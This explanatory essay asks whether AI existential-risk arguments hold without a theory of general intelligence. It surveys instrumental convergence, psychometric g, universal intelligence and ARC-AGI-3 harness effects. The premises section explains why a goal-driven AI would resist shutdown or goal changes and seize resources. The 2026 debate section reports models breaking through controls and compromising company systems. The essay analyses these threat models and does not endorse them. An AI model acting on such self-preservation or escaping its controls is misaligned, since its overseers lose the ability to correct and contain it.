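# Can AI existential risk be reasoned about from first principles without a theory of general intelligence?

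## What is the question, and why would a missing theory matter?

Arguments about existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) concern the possibility that advanced AI systems destroy humanity or permanently deprive it of control over its future. Nobody has built the kind of system these arguments describe, so there are no past cases to study. Proponents instead reason from general claims about goals, planning and capability, and they rely heavily on the word "intelligence". Yet psychologists, biologists and computer scientists have no generally accepted theory of general intelligence in humans, animals or machines. Some critics think the arguments fail without one; the computer scientist Julian Togelius has likened reasoning about superintelligence to medieval scholasticism. Defenders reply that the arguments require much less than a theory. Whether a theory is needed may well differ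 from one step of the argument to the next.

### The terms

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) defines it in almost those words, but researchers have not agreed on any one definition. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, sets a much stricter standard, requiring all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, according to a column in the Financial Express. Two people can therefore agree about everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

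*Superintelligence* is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field.

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Extinction is a catastrophe only if it comes early. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, and that a species that lasted as long as physics allowed would have suffered no catastrophe. The second half of the definition covers a humanity that survives but permanently loses any say over its future.

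A *first-principles argument* derives a conclusion about future AI from general premises about goals, optimisation (the search for whatever best serves some aim) and capability. An insurer, by contrast, prices fire cover by counting past fires. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo (2020) set out to rethink each claim without taking earlier ones for granted. His argument still relies partly on observation. He often compares AI development with the evolution of human intelligence, because humans are the best example we have of general intelligence.

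### The argument in four premises

The standard argument runs as follows.

1. People can build AI systems that far exceed humans in general intelligence, and probably will.
2. The goals of those systems may differ from human goals.
3. The systems would seek power, because power is a means to almost any goal.
4. They could succeed.

If all four hold, there is some chance, of disputed size, that humanity permanently loses control of its future.

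The first premise goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined such a machine as one that can far surpass any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. In a passage that Vernor Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity*, Good said he thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

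Omohundro (2007) first stated the third premise in full in *The Basic AI Drives*, arguing that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves, guard their goals against change and acquire resources, "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom (2012) named the two theses behind premises 2 and 3 in *The Superintelligent Will*, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the whole argument to a wide readership. Ngo restated it for the machine learning era as the "second species" argument, which holds that humans control the Earth through their intelligence and could become second to AI systems that outdo them at the tasks they rely on to keep that control.

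Premise 2 rests on the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. The commentator in *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) could not find a definition of this difference in Bostrom's book. Bostrom's examples of possible final goals include counting the grains of sand on Boracay and calculating decimal places of pi indefinitely. The "almost" allows for exceptions. A system with very low intelligence may lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent system that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

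Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A being could have a great deal of that skill and still lack whatever faculty grasps moral truths, so the definition answers the objection that a truly intelligent being would see that counting sand is pointless. But it also makes the thesis a claim about one kind of skill, and a definition can't settle whether the minds people actually build will have that skill without the rest. Bostrom also doesn't claim that bad goals are likely, only that most combinations of goal and intelligence are logically possible. Claims about which goals to expect need further support, such as Ngo's points that human desires are complex and nuanced and that developers have inadequate tools for shaping the goals of AI systems.

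Premise 3 rests on *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. A system whose only final goal is to calculate pi need not value its own existence. But it would produce fewer digits if someone switched it off or gave it a new goal, so it has a reason to prevent both. It also has a reason to acquire more computers, because they would let it calculate more digits. A system whose only final goal is to count grains of sand would have much the same reasons. Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" for this because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns without any urge to do so, because failing to file would interfere with much else that they want. Bostrom also lists exceptions. For instance, an agent might deliberately change its own final goals so that others could trust it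 to keep a bargain.

This thesis is attractive to anyone without a theory of intelligence because Bostrom thinks it may allow people to predict some of what a superintelligence would do while knowing "virtually nothing" about its final goals. The prediction assumes that the system has goals and plans for achieving them. Ngo makes this assumption a separate premise, that the systems will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals, while the four-premise version leaves it implicit in premises 2 and 3. He is less confident in this premise than in his other three. He is most confident that people will build superintelligent AI, then that misaligned agents would gain control, and then that the agents' goals would be misaligned. He judges each premise on the supposition that those before it in his argument are true.

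Everitt and colleagues report a similar doubt from the engineer Eric Drexler, who holds that AI tools could automate AI research to a superhuman level without any goal-pursuing agent. They cite the reply from Bostrom and the writer Gwern that people will build agents anyway because agents are more useful. That reply looks stronger than it did in 2018, since companies have now built many agents, but a system that carries out its users' tasks is still some way from one with large-scale goals of its own.

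### What a theory supplies

In the physical sciences a good theory gives people a defined quantity, a way to measure it, laws that connect it with other quantities, and limits that hold beyond the range anyone has observed. Consider a rocket that nobody has flown. Mechanics comes with definitions of mass and velocity, and engineers can measure both. The law they need is the rocket equation:

Δv = u × ln(m₀ / m₁)

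Here Δv is the speed the rocket can gain in empty space, u is the speed of the exhaust relative to the rocket, m₀ is the rocket's mass with full tanks, and m₁ is its mass with empty tanks. Suppose the exhaust leaves at 3 kilometres per second and the rocket must gain 9, roughly what it needs to reach low orbit. The logarithm must then equal 3, so the full rocket must weigh about 20 times as much as the empty one. To gain 18 kilometres per second, it must weigh about 400 times as much, and an engineer can tell that this design is hopeless before building it.

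Physicists have used such knowledge on a question of human survival. *Superintelligence*, an Idle Words talk sceptical of AI risk, describes the worry that the first nuclear explosion might start a runaway reaction. According to the talk, the fireball would be hotter than anything in the Earth's history, so past cases were no help. The physicists at Los Alamos analysed the risk and found a satisfactory margin of safety. They trusted their analysis because the laws of nuclear reactions were simple and fairly well understood.

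With an accepted theory of general intelligence, people could say what general intelligence is, how it arises, how to measure it across kinds of mind, and what it can and cannot achieve. In late November 2026 Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. But there is no agreed scale for intelligence, as there is for weight, on which one mind could be 1,000 times smarter than another. The same problem affects claims about an intelligence explosion. Everitt and colleagues cite the computer scientist Toby Walsh's objection that growth which looks exponential on one measure may look linear on another.

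Good expected that designing an ultraintelligent machine would first require us to "understand more about the human brain or human thought or both". He guessed correctly that vast artificial neural circuitry would be involved, but developers have built highly capable neural networks without that understanding. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, made this point in a speech covered in NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years*. He said people assume that whoever builds a system understands it, as engineers understand a bridge, but "we haven't built AI like that".

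Without a theory of general intelligence, AI researchers cannot derive a catastrophe the way an engineer derives a mass ratio, or give an all-clear like the one from Los Alamos. But a general result does not always require a complete theory, or even a correct one. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out the greatest efficiency that any heat engine can reach, whatever its design, while still believing that heat was a kind of fluid. Defenders of the risk argument say instrumental convergence is a similar result, one that applies to agents in general regardless of the details of any particular mind. Much of the dispute is about whether that comparison is justified.

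### Three complaints

By late 2026 the question was being debated well beyond philosophy departments. According to the Financial Express column, OpenAI models broke through their controls in July and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic, Meta and Google have since reported incidents of their own. An Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at over 10% (McGreevy, 2026, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*). In Congress, Yassamin Ansari has called for a ban on artificial superintelligence. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismisses predictions of an AI apocalypse as "complete nonsense", and the science writer Philip Ball's essay *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) includes the charge that the AI industry itself imposed the story.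 The psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander have traded open letters on the subject, including Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). Pinker returned to it on 23 November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which, according to its subtitle, separates AI safety from AI doom.

Many critics argue that the whole framing is unscientific. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) collects their epithets, including "vacuous", "pseudoscientific" and "crypto-religious". Yampolskiy is a partisan who compares denial of AI risk with denial of climate change, but his collection is useful because the words do not all mean the same thing. Critics often treat three complaints as one, though each needs a different answer.

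One concern is that the terms have no clear meaning. If nobody can say what general intelligence is, then "far more of it than any human has" may describe nothing in particular. Ngo admits that the short form of his argument relies on "several vague concepts and intuitions". A precise definition can cause a different problem by making a premise true through wording alone. Everitt and colleagues use a definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, on which intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They infer that when two agents with very different levels of intelligence have conflicting goals, the more intelligent one will typically win. This follows almost directly from the definition, so premise 4 needs little further support, but premise 1, the claim that people can build something that fits the definition, needs more. A commenter on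 Ngo's essay made a related objection and asked for a definition that left it to evidence whether smarter agents do better. Ngo agreed that a definition in terms of mental processes, such as planning and abstraction, would be an improvement.

Critics also complain that nobody can test the claims. This differs from complaining that the claims are vague, because a clear statement can still be impossible to check, such as one about how many tyrannosaurs were alive on a given morning. Yampolskiy concedes that researchers cannot test superintelligent systems for safety because none exist, and for that reason he is willing to call doubt about them scepticism rather than denial. Researchers can test existing systems, but people disagree about what those tests show about much stronger ones. If the prediction of extinction came true, no scientist would be alive to confirm it.

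The remaining complaint is that the probabilities have no basis, which can be true even when a claim is clear and testable. A space probe might some day show whether microbes live under the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa, but nobody has a record of similar moons from which to estimate the odds. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work helped to found modern AI, told the BBC in September that the risks are hard to predict because humanity has never created anything smarter than itself. When asked whether the chance that AI kills humans exceeds 10%, he seemed to think that was a reasonable estimate. A critic will ask what that estimate is based on if the risks are so hard to predict.

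Answering one complaint does not answer the others. A mathematician could define superintelligence exactly and still have no experiment to run, and a forecaster could assign a number to a meaningless phrase. Each complaint therefore needs its own test, starting with the terms, then the claims, and then the numbers.

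## What do psychology and biology know about general intelligence in humans and animals?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. This is among the most reliable findings from more than a century of research on human intelligence. The *g factor* is a statistical summary of this tendency. If scientists have already measured anything that could be called "general intelligence", it is g.

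### From test scores to g

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman measured how children's results in several school subjects correlated with one another and with their ability to tell musical notes apart. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means that they have no such relationship, and a negative number means that high scores on one tend to go with low scores on the other. All of Spearman's correlations were positive. The table shows four of his six measures.

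| | Classics | French | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.45 | |
| *Loading on g* | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Classics and French are both language subjects, so their high correlation is no surprise. It is harder to see why children who were good at Classics should also have been good at telling notes apart. Spearman supposed that every score has two parts:

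score = (loading × g) + a part specific to that test

Here g is the child's standing on a factor that all the tests share, and a test's loading is how strongly it depends on g. If this model is right, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings. Factor analysis finds the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations. For Classics and mathematics, the loadings give 0.96 × 0.75 = 0.72, close to the 0.70 that Spearman observed. The fit is looser for mathematics and pitch, where the loadings give 0.50 and the observed correlation was 0.45.

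Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variation in its scores that goes along with g. For mathematics this is 0.75², or 56%. The average across Spearman's six measures is 63%, which is unusually high. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) puts the typical figure at around 40%. The rest of the variation reflects narrower abilities, such as verbal or spatial skill, and the peculiarities of single tests. Psychologists added the narrower abilities because some pairs of tests correlated more strongly than g alone could explain. Most psychologists now arrange abilities in a hierarchy with g at the top, and since John Carroll's 1993 analysis of more than 460 data sets, few have doubted that g is there.

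A test's loading is generally higher when people have to rework the material in their heads. For example, repeating a list of digits backwards has a higher loading than repeating it forwards.

g also predicts what happens outside the testing room. People with higher g tend to do better at school and at work and to be healthier, and Burkart and colleagues report that g predicts such outcomes better than specific abilities do on their own. A useful predictor can still leave most of the variation unexplained. A test that correlates at 0.3 with job performance, for example, accounts for only 9% of the differences between workers.

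Some critics think g results from how psychologists choose their tests. Howard Gardner argues in *Taking a multiple intelligences (MI) perspective* (2017) that IQ tests cover the skills schools reward and leave out musical, bodily and social intelligence. He concedes that psychologists lack comparable tests for these, so nobody knows how strongly they would correlate with the rest. Ludwig Huber, who studies animal cognition, argues in *Where is the evidence for general intelligence in nonhuman animals?* (2017) that test designers often keep a task only if it correlates with the others. Spearman's data count somewhat against both objections, since he used ordinary school subjects and the children's results in music correlated positively with everything else.

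### Three explanations of the same correlations

The 40% figure describes differences between people's scores, not the share of anyone's thinking that draws on a general faculty. What produces the correlations can't be determined from the correlations themselves, because at least three explanations fit them.

Spearman thought that all mental work draws on a single capacity, which he called mental energy, and that people have different amounts of it. Later researchers have proposed other candidates, including mental speed, and *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* describes a debate that is still lively. Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, looks promising because it correlates with g at 0.72 on average. But the cognitive scientist Franck Ramus argues in *General intelligence is an emerging property, not an evolutionary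 puzzle* (2017) that every attempt to reduce g to one such candidate has failed and that each is only one of several contributors.

In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues showed that the correlations could arise without any shared capacity. Their theory, *mutualism*, borrows its equations from ecology, where they describe species that help each other to thrive. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* gives the example of language, which helps the rest of a child's thinking to develop and benefits from it in turn. With only two abilities, the levels at which they settle are:

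x₁ = K₁ + M × x₂

x₂ = K₂ + M × x₁

K₁ and K₂ are the levels the abilities would reach without help, and M is the strength of the help. Suppose that K₁ and K₂ are independent and vary equally from person to person. Solving the equations then gives a correlation of 2M / (1 + M²) between the two abilities. The correlation is zero when M is zero and 0.38 when M is 0.2. A correlation of 0.38 is within the range seen between parts of an IQ test, even though the people in this model do not differ in any general capacity.

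Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed *process overlap theory* in 2016. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* sets out its main premise, that each test item needs several mental processes and no single process is necessary for all items. A toy example shows how this overlap can produce a general factor. Suppose test A uses processes 1 and 2, test B uses 2 and 3, and test C uses 3 and 1. If the processes vary independently and equally, and each score is the sum of the two processes used, then each pair of tests correlates at 0.5. Factor analysis will find one general factor that accounts for half the variation, even though no process is used in all three tests.

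Process-overlap theory distinguishes specific processes, which matter only for verbal or only for visual material, from general ones that control attention and memory. According to *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, strength in one specific process can make up for weakness in another of the same kind, but strength in one general process cannot make up for weakness in another. A person with poor control of attention will therefore lose marks on many different tests. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* (Schmank, Goring and colleagues, 2019) says that on this theory g is an index, not a psychological attribute. A decathlete's points total is a similar index. It is useful for ranking athletes, but it doesn't correspond to any particular part of the body.

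All three explanations lead to positive correlations, so a single round of testing is unlikely to settle the matter. Researchers can learn more by tracking how abilities change. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (Kievit et al., 2017) reports on 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom were tested twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and vice versa. Mutualism predicts this two-way pattern, but the theory of a single capacity and "investment theory", in which reasoning helps knowledge grow, do not.

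Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same thing in 227 children aged six to eight. They also checked their test with a simulation, in which data like theirs almost always favoured a rival model when that model was true. Still, both studies covered only two abilities and observed growth without intervening in it. The 2017 study compared three accounts, which did not include process overlap theory.

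Training experiments could help distinguish the theories. If g is one capacity, strengthening it should raise scores on every kind of test, including tests unlike the training. If process overlap theory is right, only tests that use the trained process should improve. *Negative results are needed to show the specific value of a cultural explanation for g* (Arslan and colleagues, 2017) cites a review which concluded that existing human studies cannot establish such broad transfer. Brain research has not identified a single source of g either. *Overemphasized "g"* cites work in which a general factor computed from brain measurements appeared to be a product of those measurements, not their common cause. The evidence leans against a single capacity, though more than one of these explanations could be partly true.

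### General factors in animals

If g depended on language or schooling, other animals should not have it. Burkart and colleagues reviewed studies in which researchers tested many members of one species on several tasks. The standard battery for mice has five tasks, including finding a way through a maze, telling odours apart and learning to avoid something unpleasant. The table gives some of the results.

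| Species | Animals per study | Variation explained by the general factor |
|---|---|---|
| Mice | 21 to 241 | usually 30–40% |
| Rhesus macaques | 30 | 48% |
| Border collies | 68 | 17% |
| Bowerbirds (two studies) | 21 and 11 | 28% and 44% |
| New Zealand robins | 16 | 34% |

Not every study found a general factor. A study of 60 mice did not, and the results for chimpanzees conflict. Herrmann and colleagues analysed 15 tasks in 106 chimpanzees and found that one factor was not enough to explain the results. Hopkins and colleagues gave 99 chimpanzees a shorter version of the same battery and did find a general factor, which they found again when they retested 86 of the animals two years later. The difference may be partly statistical, since Herrmann's team sorted the tasks into domains beforehand and Hopkins's team did not. Herrmann's team also found no general factor in 105 human two-year-olds.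 Because the factor appears so reliably in human test scores, its absence here suggests a problem with the battery or the analysis.

Newer studies have extended the list but have not made the evidence much stronger. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, added pigeons, which are useful because researchers often give them tasks similar to those they give primates. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* reports a common factor in dogs but treats it as only a statistical construct until further tests show what it measures. The correlations behind these factors can be weak. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems* lists three earlier animal studies in which 6, 8 and 12 of 15 correlations were below 0.25. Such studies typically use fewer than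 20 animals.

A general factor (g) in mice doesn't prove that mice have general intelligence. Burkart and colleagues define general intelligence as reasoning ability and flexible behaviour, and they think the case for rodents is fairly good. Mice with higher g have better selective attention and working memory, and are better at working out what a new item means by ruling out the familiar ones. When Matzel and colleagues took 21 other measurements of 43 mice, including running speed, grip strength and responses to stress, they found that g did not simply reflect fitness or fear, although it correlated with a tendency to explore.

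Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch offer a rival explanation in *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence* (2017). A harmful mutation often damages several abilities at once. An animal that carries many such mutations will do slightly worse at everything, so scores on different tasks will correlate even if a separate mechanism handles each task. Arden and Zietsch therefore expect to find a g factor in most species, whether or not those species have general intelligence. Human test scores also correlate with health and height, which fits this explanation.

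Mutations are probably not the whole explanation, however. One study in Burkart and colleagues' review tested 56 mice of the Balb/C strain, which is so inbred that its members are almost genetically identical, and g still explained 31% of the variation. Arslan and colleagues suggest that accidents in early development could have the same across-the-board effect.

### Comparing one species with another

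Researchers have also asked whether some species do better than others at everything. Burkart and colleagues call the factor in these comparisons capital G, to distinguish it from the g that describes individuals. Deaner and colleagues pooled results from 24 groups of primates on nine kinds of task and found that G correctly predicted 85% of the species rankings, with great apes ranked highest. In a separate analysis of 62 primate species, G explained 65% of the variation in innovation, tool use and similar behaviour. Species with larger brains tend to have higher G.

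These figures are higher than the 40% for humans, but a general factor explains more when the sample is more varied. A set of species ranging from lemurs to gorillas will produce a higher figure than twenty closely related species would. *A Modular Mind?* reports no general factor in 99 individuals from seven primate species, and Burkart and colleagues suggest that those species may have been too similar in G for a general factor to appear.

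It is also hard to give two species the same test. Comparisons can go wrong even within a species, whose members have much the same senses, bodies and appetites. Female marmosets and tamarins often outperform males at solving problems, but the females are keener on food, while the males spend more time watching for danger. When researchers took account of whether an animal was paying attention, the males did just as well. Species differ from each other much more than the sexes do. In memory tests with two hiding places, an animal can guess and still get the food half the time, so a low score may show only that it didn't bother to remember.

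The ranking also depends on the tasks. Arden and Zietsch note that "a smart elephant makes a lousy bat". *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* describes work in which children aged two and a half did about as well as chimpanzees on problems involving the physical world but much better on social ones.

Even if G is reliable, it might have little to do with g. Arden and Zietsch point out that harmful mutations could produce g, because they vary between members of a species, but could not produce G. Burkart and colleagues reply to the general doubt by arguing that separate mental mechanisms would be unlikely to make some species better at everything, or to track brain size so closely. Ramus disagrees, because related species build these mechanisms from the same genes and brain tissue, and a change in those shared materials would affect many abilities together.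 Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (*General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, 2017) go further and deny that a statistical abstraction of this kind supports any conclusion about how minds work or evolved.

### Why g is not a scale for minds

A person's g score gives their position relative to other people on tests designed for people. IQ scores are also relative, since test makers set the average at 100 for the population they sample. If everyone improved equally at reasoning and test makers reset the average, nobody's IQ would change.

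Psychologists cannot use g to work out how many times smarter one mind is than another, because g has no zero point and no unit. It only ranks people against others in a group, as a height percentile does. A doctor can say that a girl is taller than 90% of girls her age, and a zookeeper can say the same about a young giraffe, but those percentages do not reveal which of the two is taller. Finding out requires measuring both in the same unit, such as centimeters.

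*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes g, which is a property of a population, from measures that apply to a single agent. If a thousand perfect copies of a brilliant mathematician always got the same scores, there would be no variation from which to extract g, although each copy could solve a great many problems.

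Putting mice, humans and machines into one sample would not solve this. Factor analysis might well find a general factor, as it has in AI benchmark scores, but the factor would depend on which minds and tasks the researchers chose. It also would not show whether mice, humans and machines did well for the same reason. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* raises this doubt even about the animals already tested, because they may rely more on learned associations where humans use rules.

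To claim that a machine has far more general intelligence than any human, people need a measure that applies to individual minds of any kind. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues propose two, *capability* and *generality*, which they calculate from how an agent's success changes as tasks become harder. Comparing minds this way requires comparing the difficulty of tasks, which is also a problem because a task that is hard for an elephant may be easy for a bat.

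## Is there a theory of general intelligence in machines?

Computer scientists, unlike psychologists, have a mathematical definition of general intelligence that applies to a single agent of any kind. In principle, it could score a mouse, a person and a superintelligence on one scale without comparing them to a population. But nobody can calculate the scores, and the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice. Researchers who want usable numbers turn to puzzle games, human ability tests or statistical summaries of benchmark results. None of these measures comes with laws that predict what a much more intelligent system could do.

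### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter formalized the definition of intelligence mentioned earlier, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, by treating every task as an exchange of signals. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the money is the reward. The best policy is to guess one head every time if the coins are fair, but an intelligent player will eventually notice if they are biased and change the guess.

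An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in every possible environment, weighted and added up:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from what has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as the coin game.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
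- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ is the agent's score.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. IQ tests reward people for applying this principle. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but an examiner would mark that answer wrong.

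The formula ranks some simple machines sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would get a very low score, because it does extremely well in one fairly complex environment and badly almost everywhere else. A crude program that records which actions have led to reward would score higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible environment, judges how likely each is, and picks the action with the greatest expected reward, gets the highest score. Legg and Hutter don't know where humans would rank. They suspect that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because so much of the human brain specialises in handling information from the senses.

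K, the length of the shortest program that describes an environment, is not computable. To prove that a program is the shortest, someone would have to rule out every shorter one. Some of those programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all of them. People can therefore find upper limits for K, but no procedure always finds K itself. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) acknowledges that this makes it hard to build a practical test. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition and a test are different things. Mathematicians also have an exact definition of a random sequence, though no finite set of tests can confirm that a sequence meets it.

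### Why the ranking depends on the machine

A more serious problem is that the measure depends on a *reference machine*. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. If a language had a single command for chess, chess would be one of the simplest environments in that language. Legg and Hutter therefore measure K relative to one general-purpose computer, the reference machine, which somebody has to choose.

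Consider a world with only two environments and two agents.

| | Complexity | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First environment | 1 bit | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second environment | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Agent A scores 0.9/2 + 0.1/8 = 0.4625, and agent B scores 0.5/2 + 0.9/8 = 0.3625. A ranks as more intelligent, even though B has the higher plain average, because the first environment counts four times as much as the second. On a different reference machine, the first environment might take 3 bits to describe and the second 1. A's score would then fall to 0.1625 and B's would rise to 0.5125, reversing the ranking with no change in either agent.

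Legg and Hutter describe K as nearly independent of the machine. Any general-purpose machine can simulate another using a translation program, so switching machines changes K by no more than the length of that program. A few bits hardly matter for a long, complicated object, but K appears as an exponent in the weights, so a difference of 10 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024.

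*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much damage this can do. It describes an environment in which the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", with full reward forever, or to "hell", with no reward ever, and proves that a suitable choice of weights can give this environment 99.9% of the total. An agent then scores above 0.999 if its first action leads to heaven and below 0.001 if it leads to hell, regardless of how it performs in other environments. Similar constructions can put an agent that does nothing arbitrarily close to the top of the scale, and can put AIXI close to the bottom if its design uses one machine and the scoring uses another. Leike and Hutter call the measure, which Hutter helped to invent, "entirely subjective".

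Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory test of which machines are natural. Markus Müller looked for a stable weighting of all the machines based on how easily they imitate one another, but showed that none exists. Requiring a short translation program to and from some standard machine raises the same question of which machine to choose as the standard.

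Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. An agent that did would come out ahead on any machine. But for any agent, there are environments that reward its particular choices and punish different ones.

The 2025 paper *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind the weights in the universal intelligence formula. Simpler hypotheses may well be true more often in our world, but the formula assumes this and cannot establish it. Universal intelligence fits Julian Togelius's claim that definitions of intelligence are either precise or relevant.

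### No free lunch

The *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert published in 1996, sometimes seems to rule out general intelligence. According to the theorem, all learning methods do equally well on cases they have not seen, averaged over every possible way those cases could turn out. Suppose a light has flashed red three times and a learner has to predict whether the fourth flash will be red or green. If every sequence of colours is equally likely, three reds are as likely to be followed by green as by red. Neither prediction is better, and more observations would not help.

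The theorem doesn't rule out general ability in our world, because our world is not an even mixture of all possible ones. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists some regularities that learning systems can exploit. Many kinds of images and sounds share statistical patterns, and word frequencies follow much the same law in many languages. Images and text also both have parts made of smaller parts. Simon and colleagues think these common features partly explain why a single learning method can handle seemingly unrelated kinds of data.

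The theorem rules out a mind that does well in every conceivable world, but the argument for AI risk needs only a mind that does very well in this one. The theorem sets no limit on how much better than humans such a mind could be. Finding a limit would require knowing how much exploitable structure the world contains and how much of it humans already use, and nobody can measure either.

### Learning new skills efficiently

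In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a definition that is easier to apply. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. If two beginners reach the same standard at chess, one after fifty games and the other after five thousand, they are equally skilled, but the first learned more efficiently. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarises his argument that benchmark scores measure skill, which developers can produce with enough training data.

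Chollet built a test called ARC on this idea. In the early versions, the solver sees a few examples of coloured grids changing according to a hidden rule and has to apply the rule to a new grid. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, has released harder versions as AI systems have improved. The third, introduced in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. Players have to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan their moves. Humans can solve all the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1% when the test came out in March 2026.

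Within six months the scores had risen enormously, but they depended heavily on the *harness*, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game.

| Model | Harness | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Strands Agents' own | 99.95% (the vendor's claim) |

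In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI objected to this limit in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). When its researchers let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning between moves and condense long histories, the model solved all six levels of one game. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* accepts that it is worth testing models with both the standard harness and the Provider Adapter harness, which measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. The standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with it.

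TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though the two scores came from different harnesses. The comparable figures are 62.7% and 7.8%, still a very large improvement. Strands Agents, which makes a harness, claimed 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, an older and weaker model than Astra. If that claim holds up, much of what the test measures lies outside the model. Chollet's definition doesn't settle whether the intelligent system is the model alone or the model together with its software. A similar question arises about a mathematician with a notebook, though a notebook rarely has an effect as large as raising a score from 30% to nearly 100%.

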